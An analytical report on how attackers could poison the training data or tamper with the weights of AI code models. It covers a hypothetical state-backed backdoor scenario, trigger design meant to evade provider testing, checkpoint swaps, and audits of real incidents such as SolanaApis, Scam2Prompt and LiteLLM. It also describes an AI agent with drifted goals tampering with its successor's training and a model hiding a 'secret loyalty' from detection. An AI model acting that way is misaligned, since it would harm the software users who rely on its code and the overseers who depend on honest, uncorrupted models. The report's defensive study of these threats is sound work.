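# Data poisoning and model tampering as ways to compromise a provider of AI-written code

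## How a code model is built and served, and what compromising its provider means

A code model is a language model that writes or edits software. Some code models complete a programmer's lines, and others work as coding agents, which use tools to edit files and run commands on a user's machine. A model's provider is the organisation that trains or adapts it and serves it to users. Training, rather than line-by-line programming, produces the model's behaviour by setting its weights, the billions of learned numbers that turn an input into an output. An attacker can therefore try to make the model write code that serves the attacker's interests by planting material in its training data (data poisoning), or by making unauthorised changes to the weights or to the software that trains and serves the model (model tampering). Either way, customers receive the compromised model from a provider they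 trust.

By September 2026, AI agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of the pull requests (proposed changes to a project) on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, up from 17% in March. These figures come from Rojas (2026), *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, which draws on GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026). They measure the share of proposed changes, not lines of code. The true share is at least this high, since GitHub can count only the agents it detects. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026), a third-party tracker, puts the share at 32.5% of the public pull requests it sampled through late September.

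The companies that build the models report higher shares for their own code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged there as of May 2026. Google reported in April that AI generated 75% of its new code. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites both Google's figure and a Sonar survey, whose respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. The article warns that averaging such figures would not give an industry-wide share.

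### A hypothetical attack in 2028

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) opens with a hypothetical scenario set in late 2028, when coding agents write roughly 95% of new code at the top American technology companies. Chinese intelligence officers have spent years and billions planting backdoors one codebase at a time, but defenders keep patching them. The officers instead target one of the few agents that write most of this code. They phish employees of the leading AI company that makes it, steal several engineers' credentials, and use the access to learn how the company filters its training data. They then flood public code repositories with material designed to pass those filters, and the company uses it in its next training run.

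The resulting model introduces exploitable bugs only where it detects signs of an American codebase, such as comment conventions or the naming styles of federal contractors. The bugs are subtle and include race conditions (errors that depend on the timing of two operations), gaps in authentication logic and memory-safety flaws. They are rare enough that the bug rate stays within the normal range for AI-written software. Within weeks, banks, defence contractors and government agencies are deploying the code. The company's researchers discover the compromise nine months later. By then nobody can tell sound code from poisoned code, and government and industry have to rewrite years of infrastructure.

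The assumption about adoption now looks reasonable. Banerjee and Aarne supported their 95% figure with one engineer's remark that AI had written all of his code in December 2025, and Anthropic's company-wide figure is stronger evidence. The scenario depends more on the technical assumptions that the planted text survives filtering, that it instils such a specific behaviour, that later training leaves the behaviour in place, and that testing misses it. Banerjee and Aarne call the poisoning of public data a "spray and pray" operation because the attacker cannot control what the provider keeps or what the model learns from it.

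### From the public web to the user's machine

A provider that builds a model from scratch starts by copying text and code from the public web and public repositories. Anyone with a free account can publish there, so an outsider doesn't need to break into anything to put material where the provider's crawler may collect it.

Filters then discard duplicates, spam and other unwanted material. The provider's data engineers write and run them, and some filters are small models with their own training data. According to Banerjee and Aarne, an intruder could read the filters and write text that passes them, replace a filter with a worse one, or poison the data a filter learns from. During their break-in, the officers in the 2028 scenario only read the filters. They alter nothing at the company, so its security staff have less to find.

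Pretraining comes next and is the largest stage. The model learns to predict the next piece of text, across trillions of pieces, on a cluster of thousands of chips. The engineers who write the training code and the administrators who run the cluster can change what happens during this stage, and increasingly coding agents can too. Anthropic reports that when a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. In about two hours, according to the company, Claude had traced the fault to one debugging flag and confirmed a fix.

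Many providers skip this stage. They download open weights that another organisation has trained and published, then adapt them. The publisher has made all the earlier decisions, and the provider can rarely inspect the training data. Open models circulate widely. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) counts over 250 million downloads of the four most popular models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models.

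Post-training turns the pretrained model into a product. It includes fine-tuning on worked examples, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader scores the results. The datasets are much smaller than the crawl, and more people handle them. Data vendors hire people to write and rate examples, so a vendor's staff, or an intruder in its systems, can alter the data the provider buys. Other models write synthetic examples, through which a compromised model could pass its behaviour to a successor. Users also supply training data. GitHub trains its models on the inputs, outputs and code snippets of people on its Free, Pro and Pro+ Copilot plans unless they opt out, according to a notice on GitHub's *Agent-driven development in Copilot Applied Science*.

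Most post-training data is private, and Banerjee and Aarne conclude that poisoning it generally takes insider access. One exception they allow is that outsiders could prompt a model to give bad answers and then rate those answers highly, hoping the provider trains on the ratings. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that companies vet post-training data less strictly than text crawled from the web, since people are less likely to expect hostile text from a colleague than from the public web.

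Throughout training, the provider saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Anyone who can write to the storage that holds them can attempt what Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap, which means training a poisoned version elsewhere and putting it in place of the real one. Engineers then usually compress the finished model, storing each weight with fewer digits so that it runs faster and on cheaper hardware. Compression changes every number in the file, and it gives the developers of the conversion software, often an open-source package, a chance to alter the model. Unless the provider repeats its tests afterwards, customers use a version of the model that it has not tested.

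To serve the model, the provider loads the compressed weights onto machines that answer users' requests, often in a rented data centre. Deployment engineers choose which weights file to load. They also control the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each user's request. An attacker who could edit this prompt could add the phrase that triggers a planted behaviour. The last layer is the agent software, which sends the user's files to the model and runs the commands it returns. The software's developers can change it, as can the suppliers of the packages it depends on. The agent also reads the project's files, including configuration files that people write to direct coding agents, so anyone who can add a file to a repository has some influence over what the agent does there.

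### Backdoors, triggers and payloads

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. The output or action the attacker wants is called the payload. For a code model, the payload might be a function with an exploitable flaw, or a harmful command that the model runs itself when acting as an agent.

Fendley and colleagues distinguish concrete triggers, such as a fixed string, from meta-triggers, which are properties of the text, such as its topic or syntax. The signs of an American codebase in the 2028 scenario are meta-triggers, and they appear in the victims' code without the attacker having to put them there. But such a trigger also fires in the provider's own tests if those use American code. Banerjee and Aarne describe two ways to avoid this. Agents inside the target organisations could place a secret passphrase in chosen files, or the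 backdoor could require two conditions, including a company or agency name that evaluators are unlikely to type.

Studies of these attacks often report the poison rate, which is the share of the training data that the attacker supplied, and the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered tests in which the payload appears. The success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts each test allowed. If the payload appears with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. A backdoor that works on 5% of attempts therefore has a success rate of 5% with one attempt per test and about 40% with ten. Researchers also measure clean performance, which is how closely the poisoned model matches an unpoisoned one when no trigger is present. Attackers want a close match because a visible decline in the model's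 performance invites investigation.

Output shaping is a small, deliberate shift in what a model tends to write, such as slightly more exploitable code in chosen contexts. The 2028 attack combines it with a trigger. Untampered models write bugs too, so no single bug reveals the attack, and the only evidence is how often bugs appear.

Fendley and colleagues also distinguish data poisoning, in which the victim runs its own training procedure on the attacker's data, from what they call model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the training and hands over a finished model, as a hostile publisher of open weights would. For a provider that adopts such a model, the effect is the same as if someone had tampered with the weights before they arrived.

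### What a compromised provider is not

Information security aims to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. Stealing a model's weights breaches confidentiality, but the model still works as before for its users. Poisoning and tampering alter the model, which breaches its integrity. The same break-in can allow both theft and alteration, though reading a checkpoint and overwriting one require different permissions. Banerjee and Aarne argue that confidentiality has had growing attention and availability has had the market's attention, while integrity has lacked even an agreed framework for defence.

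Prompt injection is hostile text that a model reads at run time, for example in a web page or a bug report, and treats as an instruction. It doesn't change the weights, so it affects only the sessions in which the model reads the text, and deleting the text ends the harm. A backdoor's trigger may also arrive in a file that the agent opens, but the trigger can be a meaningless word because the harmful behaviour is already in the weights.

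Planted flaws are hardest to tell apart from ordinary insecure code. Code models learn from public software, much of it flawed, and reproduce the flaws with no attacker involved. A single vulnerable function looks the same whether the model learned it from bad examples or an attacker planted it. The pattern across many flaws differs, because accidental flaws occur where the training data was poor or the task was hard, while planted ones occur where someone can exploit them.

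### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne sort attacks on integrity by the attacker's goal for the model. Sabotage makes the model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. Subversion makes it advance the attacker's interests. They expect providers to catch most sabotage through benchmarks and performance monitoring, and they focus mostly on subversion, which they divide into three degrees.

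The mildest form of compromise is systematic bias, such as a political slant in every answer. Banerjee and Aarne consider it easy to find because it shows whenever someone asks the right question repeatedly. Backdoors are more serious and already feasible. The most serious is a secret loyalty, where the model pursues the attacker's goals across many situations without a trigger and adapts to avoid detection. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models of the time lacked the awareness and agency for this but might soon acquire them. Anthropic reports that the length of the tasks models reliably complete alone has been doubling roughly every four months, so that judgement is likely to become outdated soon.

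Output shaping is hard to place on this scale. Like bias, it may need no trigger, but the argument that bias is easy to find doesn't apply to it. An evaluator can test for bias by asking a model about Taiwan a hundred times and reading the answers, but no comparable question would reveal a two-point rise in subtle authentication errors.

### Who could do it

| Attacker | Access needed | Stages within reach |
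|---|---|---|
| Outsider with web access | An account on a public site | The crawl; user ratings; files that agents read |
| Data vendor | A contract to supply examples or ratings | Post-training data |
| Publisher of open weights | Control of its own training, and a provider that adopts the model | Everything the provider inherits |
| Insider | Legitimate credentials | Filters, post-training data, training code, checkpoints, serving |
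| State | Any of the above, through intrusion, recruitment or a compromised supplier | Potentially all |

Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the likeliest attackers because they have the motive, the money and a record of comparable operations, though fear of being caught is their main restraint. They think insiders are moderately likely attackers, including junior engineers, who handle data and weights directly, and executives, who can override security controls and explain away unusual access. They think terrorist groups could manage only crude poisoning of public data. They also include an AI agent whose goals have drifted from its developer's and which tampers with the training of its successor, a threat that older lists would not have included.

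They leave out criminal gangs, reasoning that corrupting a model is less profitable than ransomware or data theft. That reasoning applies better to chatbots than to code models. Ransomware attackers need a way into their victims' systems, and a model that writes predictable flaws into thousands of companies' software would give them one. Gangs would therefore probably have enough financial incentive to corrupt a code model, though the technical difficulty may still deter most of them.

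### A tool that corrupts what it builds

A provider is a more attractive target than a single program for any of these attackers, because a backdoor in a code model can enter every project the model works on. The market is also concentrated, with one agent, Claude Code, far ahead of all the others in Amplifying's counts. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* relays a Business Insider report that some employees of Google DeepMind, another AI company, may use Claude Code. The provider also uses its own model, so a compromised model helps write the software that filters the next model's data and runs its training.

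Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a precedent for that loop in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). A compiler turns source code, which people can read, into a binary, which the machine runs. The C compiler is itself written in C, so each version compiles the next. Thompson added two pieces of code to it. The first recognised the source of Unix's login program and compiled it so that it would also accept a password of Thompson's choosing. The second recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both additions into the new binary. After compiling this version once and installing it, Thompson could delete the additions from the source. Every later rebuild would restore them to the binary, and nobody who read the source of either program would find a trace. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification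 or scrutiny will protect you" from using untrusted code.

*Trusting Trust*, a set of online notes, records that Thompson later confirmed carrying out the attack inside the company, and that colleagues noticed only because a mistake made the compiler's binary grow by one byte each time it compiled itself.

A provider is in one respect worse off than Thompson's colleagues, who had source code specifying what the compiler binary should do. David A. Wheeler's doctoral dissertation later described a defence that relies on having the source. The defender rebuilds the compiler from it by way of a second, unrelated compiler and checks that the two results match. No source code specifies what a code model should write, and training the same model twice does not usually produce the same weights. Banerjee and Aarne point out that auditors who cannot reproduce a training run may struggle to rule out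 foul play.

A compromised code model is less certain to corrupt its successor than Thompson's compiler was. The compiler translated its successor directly, so it always passed its additions on. A code model would have to write a harmful change to the training software or data, and that change would have to pass review. How much review protects the provider depends on the reviewer. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it merges, and the company estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. But if the model that writes the code and the model that reviews it share weights, or learned from the same poisoned data, a trigger that makes the first write a flaw could also make the second approve it.

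## Documented cases and how strong the evidence is

Journalists and security companies call almost any incident in which a model passes on something harmful "AI poisoning". Four criteria help to sort these incidents: someone planted the material on purpose; it entered a model's training or, in a case of tampering, its weights; it changed what the model wrote; and someone came to harm. An attack like the one in the 2028 scenario would meet all four, but no public case does.

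| Case | Planted on purpose? | Entered training or weights? | Changed the model's output? | Harmed anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolanaApis, a fake cryptocurrency service (2024) | Yes | Probably not before the theft | Yes, apparently through web search | Yes, about $2,500 |
| Scam addresses in commercial models' code (2024–2025 models) | As scams, yes; as poison, unknown | Probably, to an unknown extent | Probably | Not measured |
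| "Basilisk Venom" and DeepSeek (2025) | Claimed | Plausible, not shown | Not shown | None known |
| ByteDance intern (2024) | Yes, according to ByteDance | Disrupted training runs | Not in any product, according to ByteDance | Costs to the company |
| LiteLLM (2026) | Yes | No sign of it | No sign of it | Yes, stolen credentials |
| Pravda propaganda network (2026 audit) | Almost certainly | Found in a common source of training text | Some signs | Not measured |
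| Poison Fountain (2026) | Yes, openly | Unknown | Unknown | None known |

### SolanaApis

On 21 November 2024 a cryptocurrency trader who posts as r_ocky.eth reported losing about $2,500 after running code from ChatGPT. The trader had wanted a bot for Pump.fun, a site where people launch and trade joke currencies on the Solana blockchain. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) retraces the conversation, which the trader published. ChatGPT first wrote a script for the wrong blockchain and then, after a correction, a general script for Solana. Both were harmless. The trader then asked for purchases to go through Pump.fun, which had no official programming interface (API) for trading. ChatGPT's next script sent its orders, along with the private key to the trader's wallet, to SolanaApis, a fake service posing as such an API.

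A private key gives full control of a wallet. Legitimate services never ask for it, because users can sign transactions on their own machines and send only the signature. The script contained errors, and the trader debugged it with ChatGPT over several rounds before it ran. Within 30 minutes someone had emptied the wallet. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, the trader complained to OpenAI and reported a fraudulent repository to GitHub, which quickly removed it. Azuma (2024), in *I never expected that AI stole my wallet*, puts the stolen funds in the suspected attacker's main wallet at more than $100,000. There were therefore probably other victims, though nothing shows how they lost their money.

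*Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* (Rashid, 2025) describes how the attackers carefully promoted the fake service, in a campaign that the security company Netcraft uncovered. They published tutorials, forum questions with answers, and dozens of GitHub repositories. Their GitHub accounts had biographies, photographs, linked social media and a believable history of coding. Netcraft found at least five developers who had copied the malicious code into their own public projects, some of which showed signs of AI coding tools such as Cursor. This suggests that the developers used AI but doesn't establish that it supplied the malicious lines, which a developer could equally have copied from a tutorial.

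The attackers planted the material deliberately, the output was harmful, and the loss was real. It is less clear whether the material had entered ChatGPT's training data. Yu Xian, the founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, called the theft an AI poisoning attack, and most of the coverage repeated that description. Rashid writes that the attackers built their accounts for AI training pipelines to index. Chen and colleagues open their paper with the theft as an example of a model absorbing malicious content. None of them checks whether ChatGPT could have found the material through live search instead, and the dates are strong evidence against the training explanation.

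The scammers registered their domain only two months before the theft, as Yu pointed out in CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk after OpenAI’s ChatGPT*. The training data of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, had ended about ten months before that registration, in November 2023, according to OpenAI's *Model release notes*. OpenAI did not extend the training data to June 2024 until January 2025, two months after the theft. ChatGPT's web search, however, launched on 31 October 2024, three weeks before the theft, according to ScriptByAI's *Timeline of ChatGPT*. An editor's note in CryptoSlate points out that the trader's screenshot includes a "sources" section, which suggests that ChatGPT had run a search.

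Some doubt remains, partly because BornCity's *ChatGPT* (2024) attributes the code to "ChatGPT 4.0", which leaves the exact model uncertain. OpenAI also updated GPT-4o the day before the theft, and examples used in post-training can be newer than a model's official cutoff. But for training to be the channel, a scam site's documentation would have had to get from a new domain into OpenAI's post-training data within two months. Search is a much simpler explanation. It also fits Chen and colleagues' observation that the fake service's documentation repeated the key words of the trader's request almost exactly, since such a page would rank well in a search.

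The distinction matters to a provider because the remedies differ. If the scam reached the model through search, OpenAI could have prevented the theft by screening search results, but not by retraining the model. In August 2025, after the scam had been publicized, Chen and colleagues found the service still running under a slightly different address. By then its documentation had been on the public web long enough for a crawler to collect it for later models.

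### Scam addresses in commercial models' code

Chen and colleagues then measured how often models without a search tool write scam addresses into code. They started from two public blocklists, one maintained by the wallet company MetaMask and one by the security company PhishFort, with about 307,000 entries in total. Most of the sites were dead or unusable, which left 28,570 pages. For each page, a language model read the visible text and wrote programming requests that the page might help to answer. They instructed it to write requests likely to lead another model to that specific page.

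Three models wrote 265,114 such prompts. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3) each wrote one program per prompt. Software extracted the web addresses from each program and submitted them to three detectors: ChainPatrol, Google Safe Browsing and SecLookup. An address counted as malicious if any detector flagged it. On average, 4.24% of the programs contained a malicious address, and the rate ranged from 3.19% to 5.94% across the twelve pairings of prompt writer and code writer. These figures come from runs with the models' random variation turned off, but the rate was much the same when it was turned up.

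A working programmer would not encounter scam addresses nearly that often, since every prompt in the experiment began with a scam page. The higher figures that people often quote from the same study are even less representative of everyday use. To build a reusable test, Chen and colleagues took the 3,150 prompts, 1.2% of the total, on which all four models had written a malicious address. They kept all 1,159 that named no scam address and a random 400 of those that did. Three reviewers then removed 182 that were not coding requests, such as requests to summarise a site's features. The researchers gave the remaining 1,377 prompts to seven models from 2025.

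| Model | Prompts blocked by content filters | Malicious, share of all prompts | Malicious, share of completed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 553 | 12.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5 | 24 | 22.0% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 115 | 34.3% | 37.8% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 18 | 43.4% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 44.4% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 3 | 45.6% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12 | 47.3% | 47.9% |

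The study included only prompts that the original four models had failed on, so the higher rates (12.9% to 47.3%, compared with 4.24%) do not show that models got worse between 2024 and 2025. Chen and colleagues call these stress-test rates and warn against reading them as estimates of everyday incidence. The ranking also depends on how one treats refusals. Gemini 2.5 Pro comes first largely because its filters blocked 40% of the prompts. Among completed answers, it did about as well as GPT-5.

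It is harder to say how much of this comes from scam pages in the training data. The models could not search, so they generated the addresses themselves, but a model can generate an address that was not in its training data. Several sample prompts in Chen and colleagues' conference slides name the scam's brand, even where they omit its address. One is a request for a script that uses the HalkBit API to trade cryptocurrencies. A model could answer by adding a common domain ending to the brand name, and if a scammer owns that domain, the detectors will flag it.

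Chen and colleagues cite the overlap between the models' outputs as evidence of memorisation. All four original models, which come from three companies, produced the same 2,029 malicious domains, and the researchers infer that the companies had crawled the same scam pages. However, only 1,119 full addresses appeared in the output of all four. Guessing would give a similar pattern, because the models would agree on the obvious domain for a brand but make up different versions of the rest of the address. The models also wrote addresses that were on neither blocklist, and MetaMask's maintainers confirmed 62 of these as scam sites and added them, though lucky guesses could also produce unlisted scam addresses. Prompts about brands that don't exist would help to measure how much the models guess. Some memorisation seems very likely to me given how widely scammers publish, but the audit doesn't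 show how much.

*Scam2Prompt*'s labels come from automated tools, as *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) notes in its review of an earlier version, and a rule that accepts any single flag will mislabel some innocent sites. Scammers write the pages to deceive people, and there is no evidence that these scammers were aiming at training data. It is still worrying for a provider that the models wrote many addresses that were already on public blocklists.

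Chen and colleagues ran 3,452 malicious outputs through two general-purpose safety filters. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of them, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.4%. Giving GPT-4o web search and telling it to check every address cut its rate of malicious outputs from 50% to 29%. The researchers recommend a simpler measure, checking the addresses in generated code against blocklists before the user sees the code. They knew of no commercial model that did this when they wrote.

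Nobody appears to have published results on these prompts for models released in 2026. The closest recent test is of a related failure, where a model tells the user to install a software package that doesn't exist. An attacker can register the invented name and fill the package with malware. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports that five current models invented 3.63% to 5.02% of the package names they mentioned, about the same rate as the best commercial models of 2024. At least 23 of the names the models suggested had already hosted malware, which the package registries had since removed. This attack doesn't require poisoning, because the attacker only has to learn which names the models tend to invent. But the results suggest that newer models still write unverified outside references into code.

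### Basilisk Venom

In January 2025 Marco Figueroa, who works on the AI bug-bounty programme 0DIN, announced a real-world case of data poisoning in R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The original account is *Poison in the Pipeline* (2025), which he wrote with Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous researcher who publishes jailbreaks (prompts that get models to ignore their safety rules). According to the account, a short prompt that mentioned Pliny's work made R1 drop its restrictions without a live internet connection. They conclude that DeepSeek had trained R1 on Pliny's GitHub repository, which holds jailbreaks for more than 25 models.

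DeepSeek may well have trained R1 on the repository, since a crawler that collects public code could easily have picked it up. But a model can learn about jailbreaks from a web page without acquiring a backdoor. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator examined no training data and base their claim on one prompt. They don't report comparing R1 with a model trained before the repository existed, or trying the same prompt with an invented name in place of Pliny's. Without such controls, they can't rule out that the prompt worked simply because it asked R1 to behave as though it had no rules.

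They also argue from timing. In July 2024 Dominick Romano, who hosts online discussions about AI, predicted that planted text would take about six months to affect new models. The R1 jailbreak surfaced six months later, but the timing would match his prediction whatever had caused R1's behaviour.

A similar incident from the same weeks had a different cause. Pliny got Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max to produce obscene song lyrics, and said the trick used the model's search tool to fetch text planted online months earlier. In The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks classifies this as indirect prompt injection and says it could become data poisoning if a model were trained on the same repositories. Neither incident involved insecure code or had any known victims.

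### The ByteDance intern

In the best-known insider case, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that it had fired an intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. The case involved no planted text. The company said its commercial products and large language models were unaffected. It also said online claims that the interference had hit more than 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars were seriously exaggerated. The following month, Chinese media reported that ByteDance was suing the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

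In Banerjee and Aarne's terms, this was alleged sabotage, not subversion. The intern was accused of making training fail, and nobody has suggested that a model ended up with hidden behaviour. Most of what the public knows comes from ByteDance, which had an interest in playing down the damage. The case is still relevant to custody of the weights because, if the company's account is right, a junior employee with ordinary access could interfere with training runs. Someone with the same access who wanted to plant hidden behaviour would have tried to keep the runs working, so the failures that draw attention to sabotage would not have occurred.

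### LiteLLM and the attacks that followed

In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM, an open-source package that passes requests from software to the models of OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers and is downloaded about 3.4 million times a day. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* traces the attack to Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. An intruder had stolen a Trivy access token in late February. Trivy's developer, Aqua Security, replaced its credentials, but not all at once, and on 19 March TeamPCP used some that still worked to insert malicious code into the scanner. Scanners can read much of the system they check, so the altered Trivy collected passwords and keys from the projects that used it. The group could then use these to publish its own versions of LiteLLM.

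The attackers published two malicious versions of the package on 24 March, 13 minutes apart. The code searched for more than 50 kinds of secret, including cloud credentials and the keys that customers use to reach AI models. It also installed a backdoor in the ordinary security sense, a hidden program that let the attackers run further commands on the machine. A researcher at the company FutureSearch investigated after a bug in the code made machines run out of memory and crash. PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, withdrew both versions within about three hours. By then the package had reached other AI software, and several projects, including the coding agent OpenHands, issued fixes that day to avoid the bad versions.

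Trend Micro found no sign that the campaign had singled out AI companies, and at the time of its report nobody had publicly confirmed that the attackers had used the stolen credentials. The attacks continued, and Trend Micro had counted at least seven waves by May, according to VentureBeat, including one on 12 May that hit Mistral AI, a French company that trains its own models. Security firms are highly confident that TeamPCP carried out three of the seven, but the Mistral attack is not among those three. On 20 May GitHub confirmed that an altered extension for the code editor VS Code had let in attackers, who stole about 3,800 repositories.

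Nobody has publicly reported that any of these attacks altered a model. However, the attackers stole cloud credentials that might have let them swap a provider's model by overwriting its checkpoints. It is not known whether any of the credentials carried that permission.

TeamPCP's choices are also evidence about whether criminals would bother to corrupt a code model. Google classes TeamPCP as financially motivated. The group stole credentials, which it could use or sell at once, much as Banerjee and Aarne would expect. But it also spent months inserting malicious code into tools that developers trust, and a corrupted code model would offer much the same opportunity.

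### Planted text in training data

The clearest evidence that deliberately planted material reaches training data comes from propaganda. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI to publish millions of articles. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports an audit that found the network's articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training text, along with signs that models had absorbed them. DFRLab thinks the network was almost certainly intended to shape what models say. A provider's filters may discard a page before training, so its presence in Common Crawl does not prove that any particular model learned from it. The audit does show that a well-funded publisher can get text into the data that developers start with, before filtering.

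Poison Fountain is an attempt to do the same with code. Its organisers openly invite website owners to serve AI crawlers faulty programs whose logic errors are hard to spot. Red Hot Cyber, citing The Register, says that five people run the project and that some of them work for large American AI companies. If they do, they may also have access to training data from the inside. The project aims to degrade models in general, so it is again sabotage, and there is no public evidence that it has affected any model.

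Other recent incidents show how readily people blame poisoning. When ChatGPT recommended fake shops posing as the British retailer Russell & Bromley in 2026, a fraud specialist suggested that scammers might have poisoned its training data. Futurism's *ChatGPT caught recommending scam products* reports the suggestion but gives no evidence that the cause was poisoning rather than a bad search result. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* mentions malware that researchers found in May 2026 in the top trending model repository on Hugging Face. Such malware attacks the computer that downloads the files and can do so without changing how the model behaves.

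### No confirmed compromise of a major provider's code model

As of December 2026, no major provider has publicly confirmed that an attacker compromised its code model through training data or weights, and no outside researcher has demonstrated such a compromise. Researchers have altered downloadable models in the laboratory. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code for some customers, but nobody has shown that this behaviour was planted. There is no reliable estimate of how common poisoning is. Vectra AI searched analyst reports and surveys for one and found none.

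No popular model is known to have been made to write obviously malicious code, which is decent evidence that crude attacks on major providers' training have been rare or have failed. Millions of people run the output of such models, and some would probably trace the damage back, as the trader did with SolanaApis. The lack of known cases is much weaker evidence against a backdoor that adds ordinary-looking flaws for a few chosen customers. Those customers would see bugs of a kind they already expect, and a provider that found the cause would have commercial reasons to keep quiet. Even the LiteLLM attackers' code, which ran on large numbers of machines, might have gone unnoticed for days or weeks if a bug in it had not crashed those machines.

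## Keeping planted text out of the pretraining data

Material that an outsider publishes can affect a model only if it reaches the pretraining corpus. Most early research on poisoning assumed that it would, and measured the damage. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) identifies two ways an attacker could ensure that it does.

One attack exploited datasets distributed as lists of web addresses. Each entry in LAION-400M, a large image dataset, paired an image's address with a caption, and users downloaded the images themselves. Domain names lapse when their owners stop paying, and whoever buys a lapsed domain decides what later downloaders receive. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images. The researchers bought some lapsed domains, served nothing harmful and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more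 than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They searched two datasets for signs of a real attack and found none.

The other attack exploited Wikipedia, which publishes a downloadable snapshot of itself twice a month. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot software visited articles in a fixed order, so an attacker could predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article and edit it just beforehand. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves. From past records, they estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of the English articles in a snapshot this way, though bans and rate limits would probably have kept a real attacker well below that.

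The remedies for both attacks have drawbacks. A dataset's maintainer can publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, and downloaders can discard whatever doesn't match. When the researchers tried this on a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million matched. Resizing or re-encoding an image changes its hash, so the check would have discarded many harmless files. For Wikipedia, they proposed holding each snapshot for a day and applying moderators' corrections before release, which would raise the share of vandalism caught from about 50% to 90%. Neither remedy suits Common Crawl, the source of most pretraining text, because it has no trusted original to compare against and no moderators.

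### From a comment box to the corpus

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied this harder case. Their attacker runs software that posts comments on other people's websites and doesn't know which pages a provider will collect. The researchers estimated the chance that text aimed at a random crawled page reaches the final corpus:

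$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page accepts text}) \times P(\text{crawler captures it}) \times P(\text{filters keep it})$$

Each probability after the first assumes success at the previous step. To estimate the first, they scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and detected comment sections on 3.4%. To estimate the second, they worked on saved pages instead of posting on live sites. They replaced the existing comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, then ran the text-extraction software used to build open corpora. It kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

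For the third, they used the filters behind Dolma 3, an openly documented pretraining corpus. Rules about length, repetition and symbols kept 28.8% of the pages, an English-language filter kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the rest. Together the filters kept about 5.5%. The full product is

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

or about 0.13%. In earlier experiments, 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor. To get that many into the corpus, the attacker would have to try about $250/0.0013$, or 190,000, pages.

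That figure overstates the attacker's work in one respect, because software can skip the nearly 97% of those pages that have no comment section. The attacker would need to post only about 6,300 comments ($250/(0.719 \times 0.055)$), which is a small job for a spammer.

In other respects, the estimate makes the attack look easier than it would be. In a larger sample, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments accepted posts without an account. An attacker unwilling to create accounts would have to search about 820,000 pages to find enough open ones. Moderators and spam filters, which can't be detected from a saved page, would delete some comments before a crawler returned. And 250 short comments would probably be less effective than 250 whole documents.

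The filters evaluate each page as a whole, so a comment's survival depends mainly on the page around it. Filtering kept 7.2% of pages with their original comments and a similar share, 5.5%, of pages with planted ones. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise the comments over several rounds to get past the filters, but survival did not significantly improve. Raising the quality threshold would therefore do little to remove a planted comment from a good page. An attacker could also run the public filters first and post only on pages that pass, which would cut the number of comments needed to a few hundred.

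Graf and colleagues found that advertisements fail as a way to plant text, though they look even easier to use because anyone can buy space on thousands of sites at once. Common Crawl saves a page before its scripts run, so the advertisements haven't loaded. The researchers found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most of the advertisements appeared inside frames that browsers keep separate from the page's own text. About 6% of the slots contained readable text, but it was Google's automatic topic links or stray code, and no advertiser had written it.

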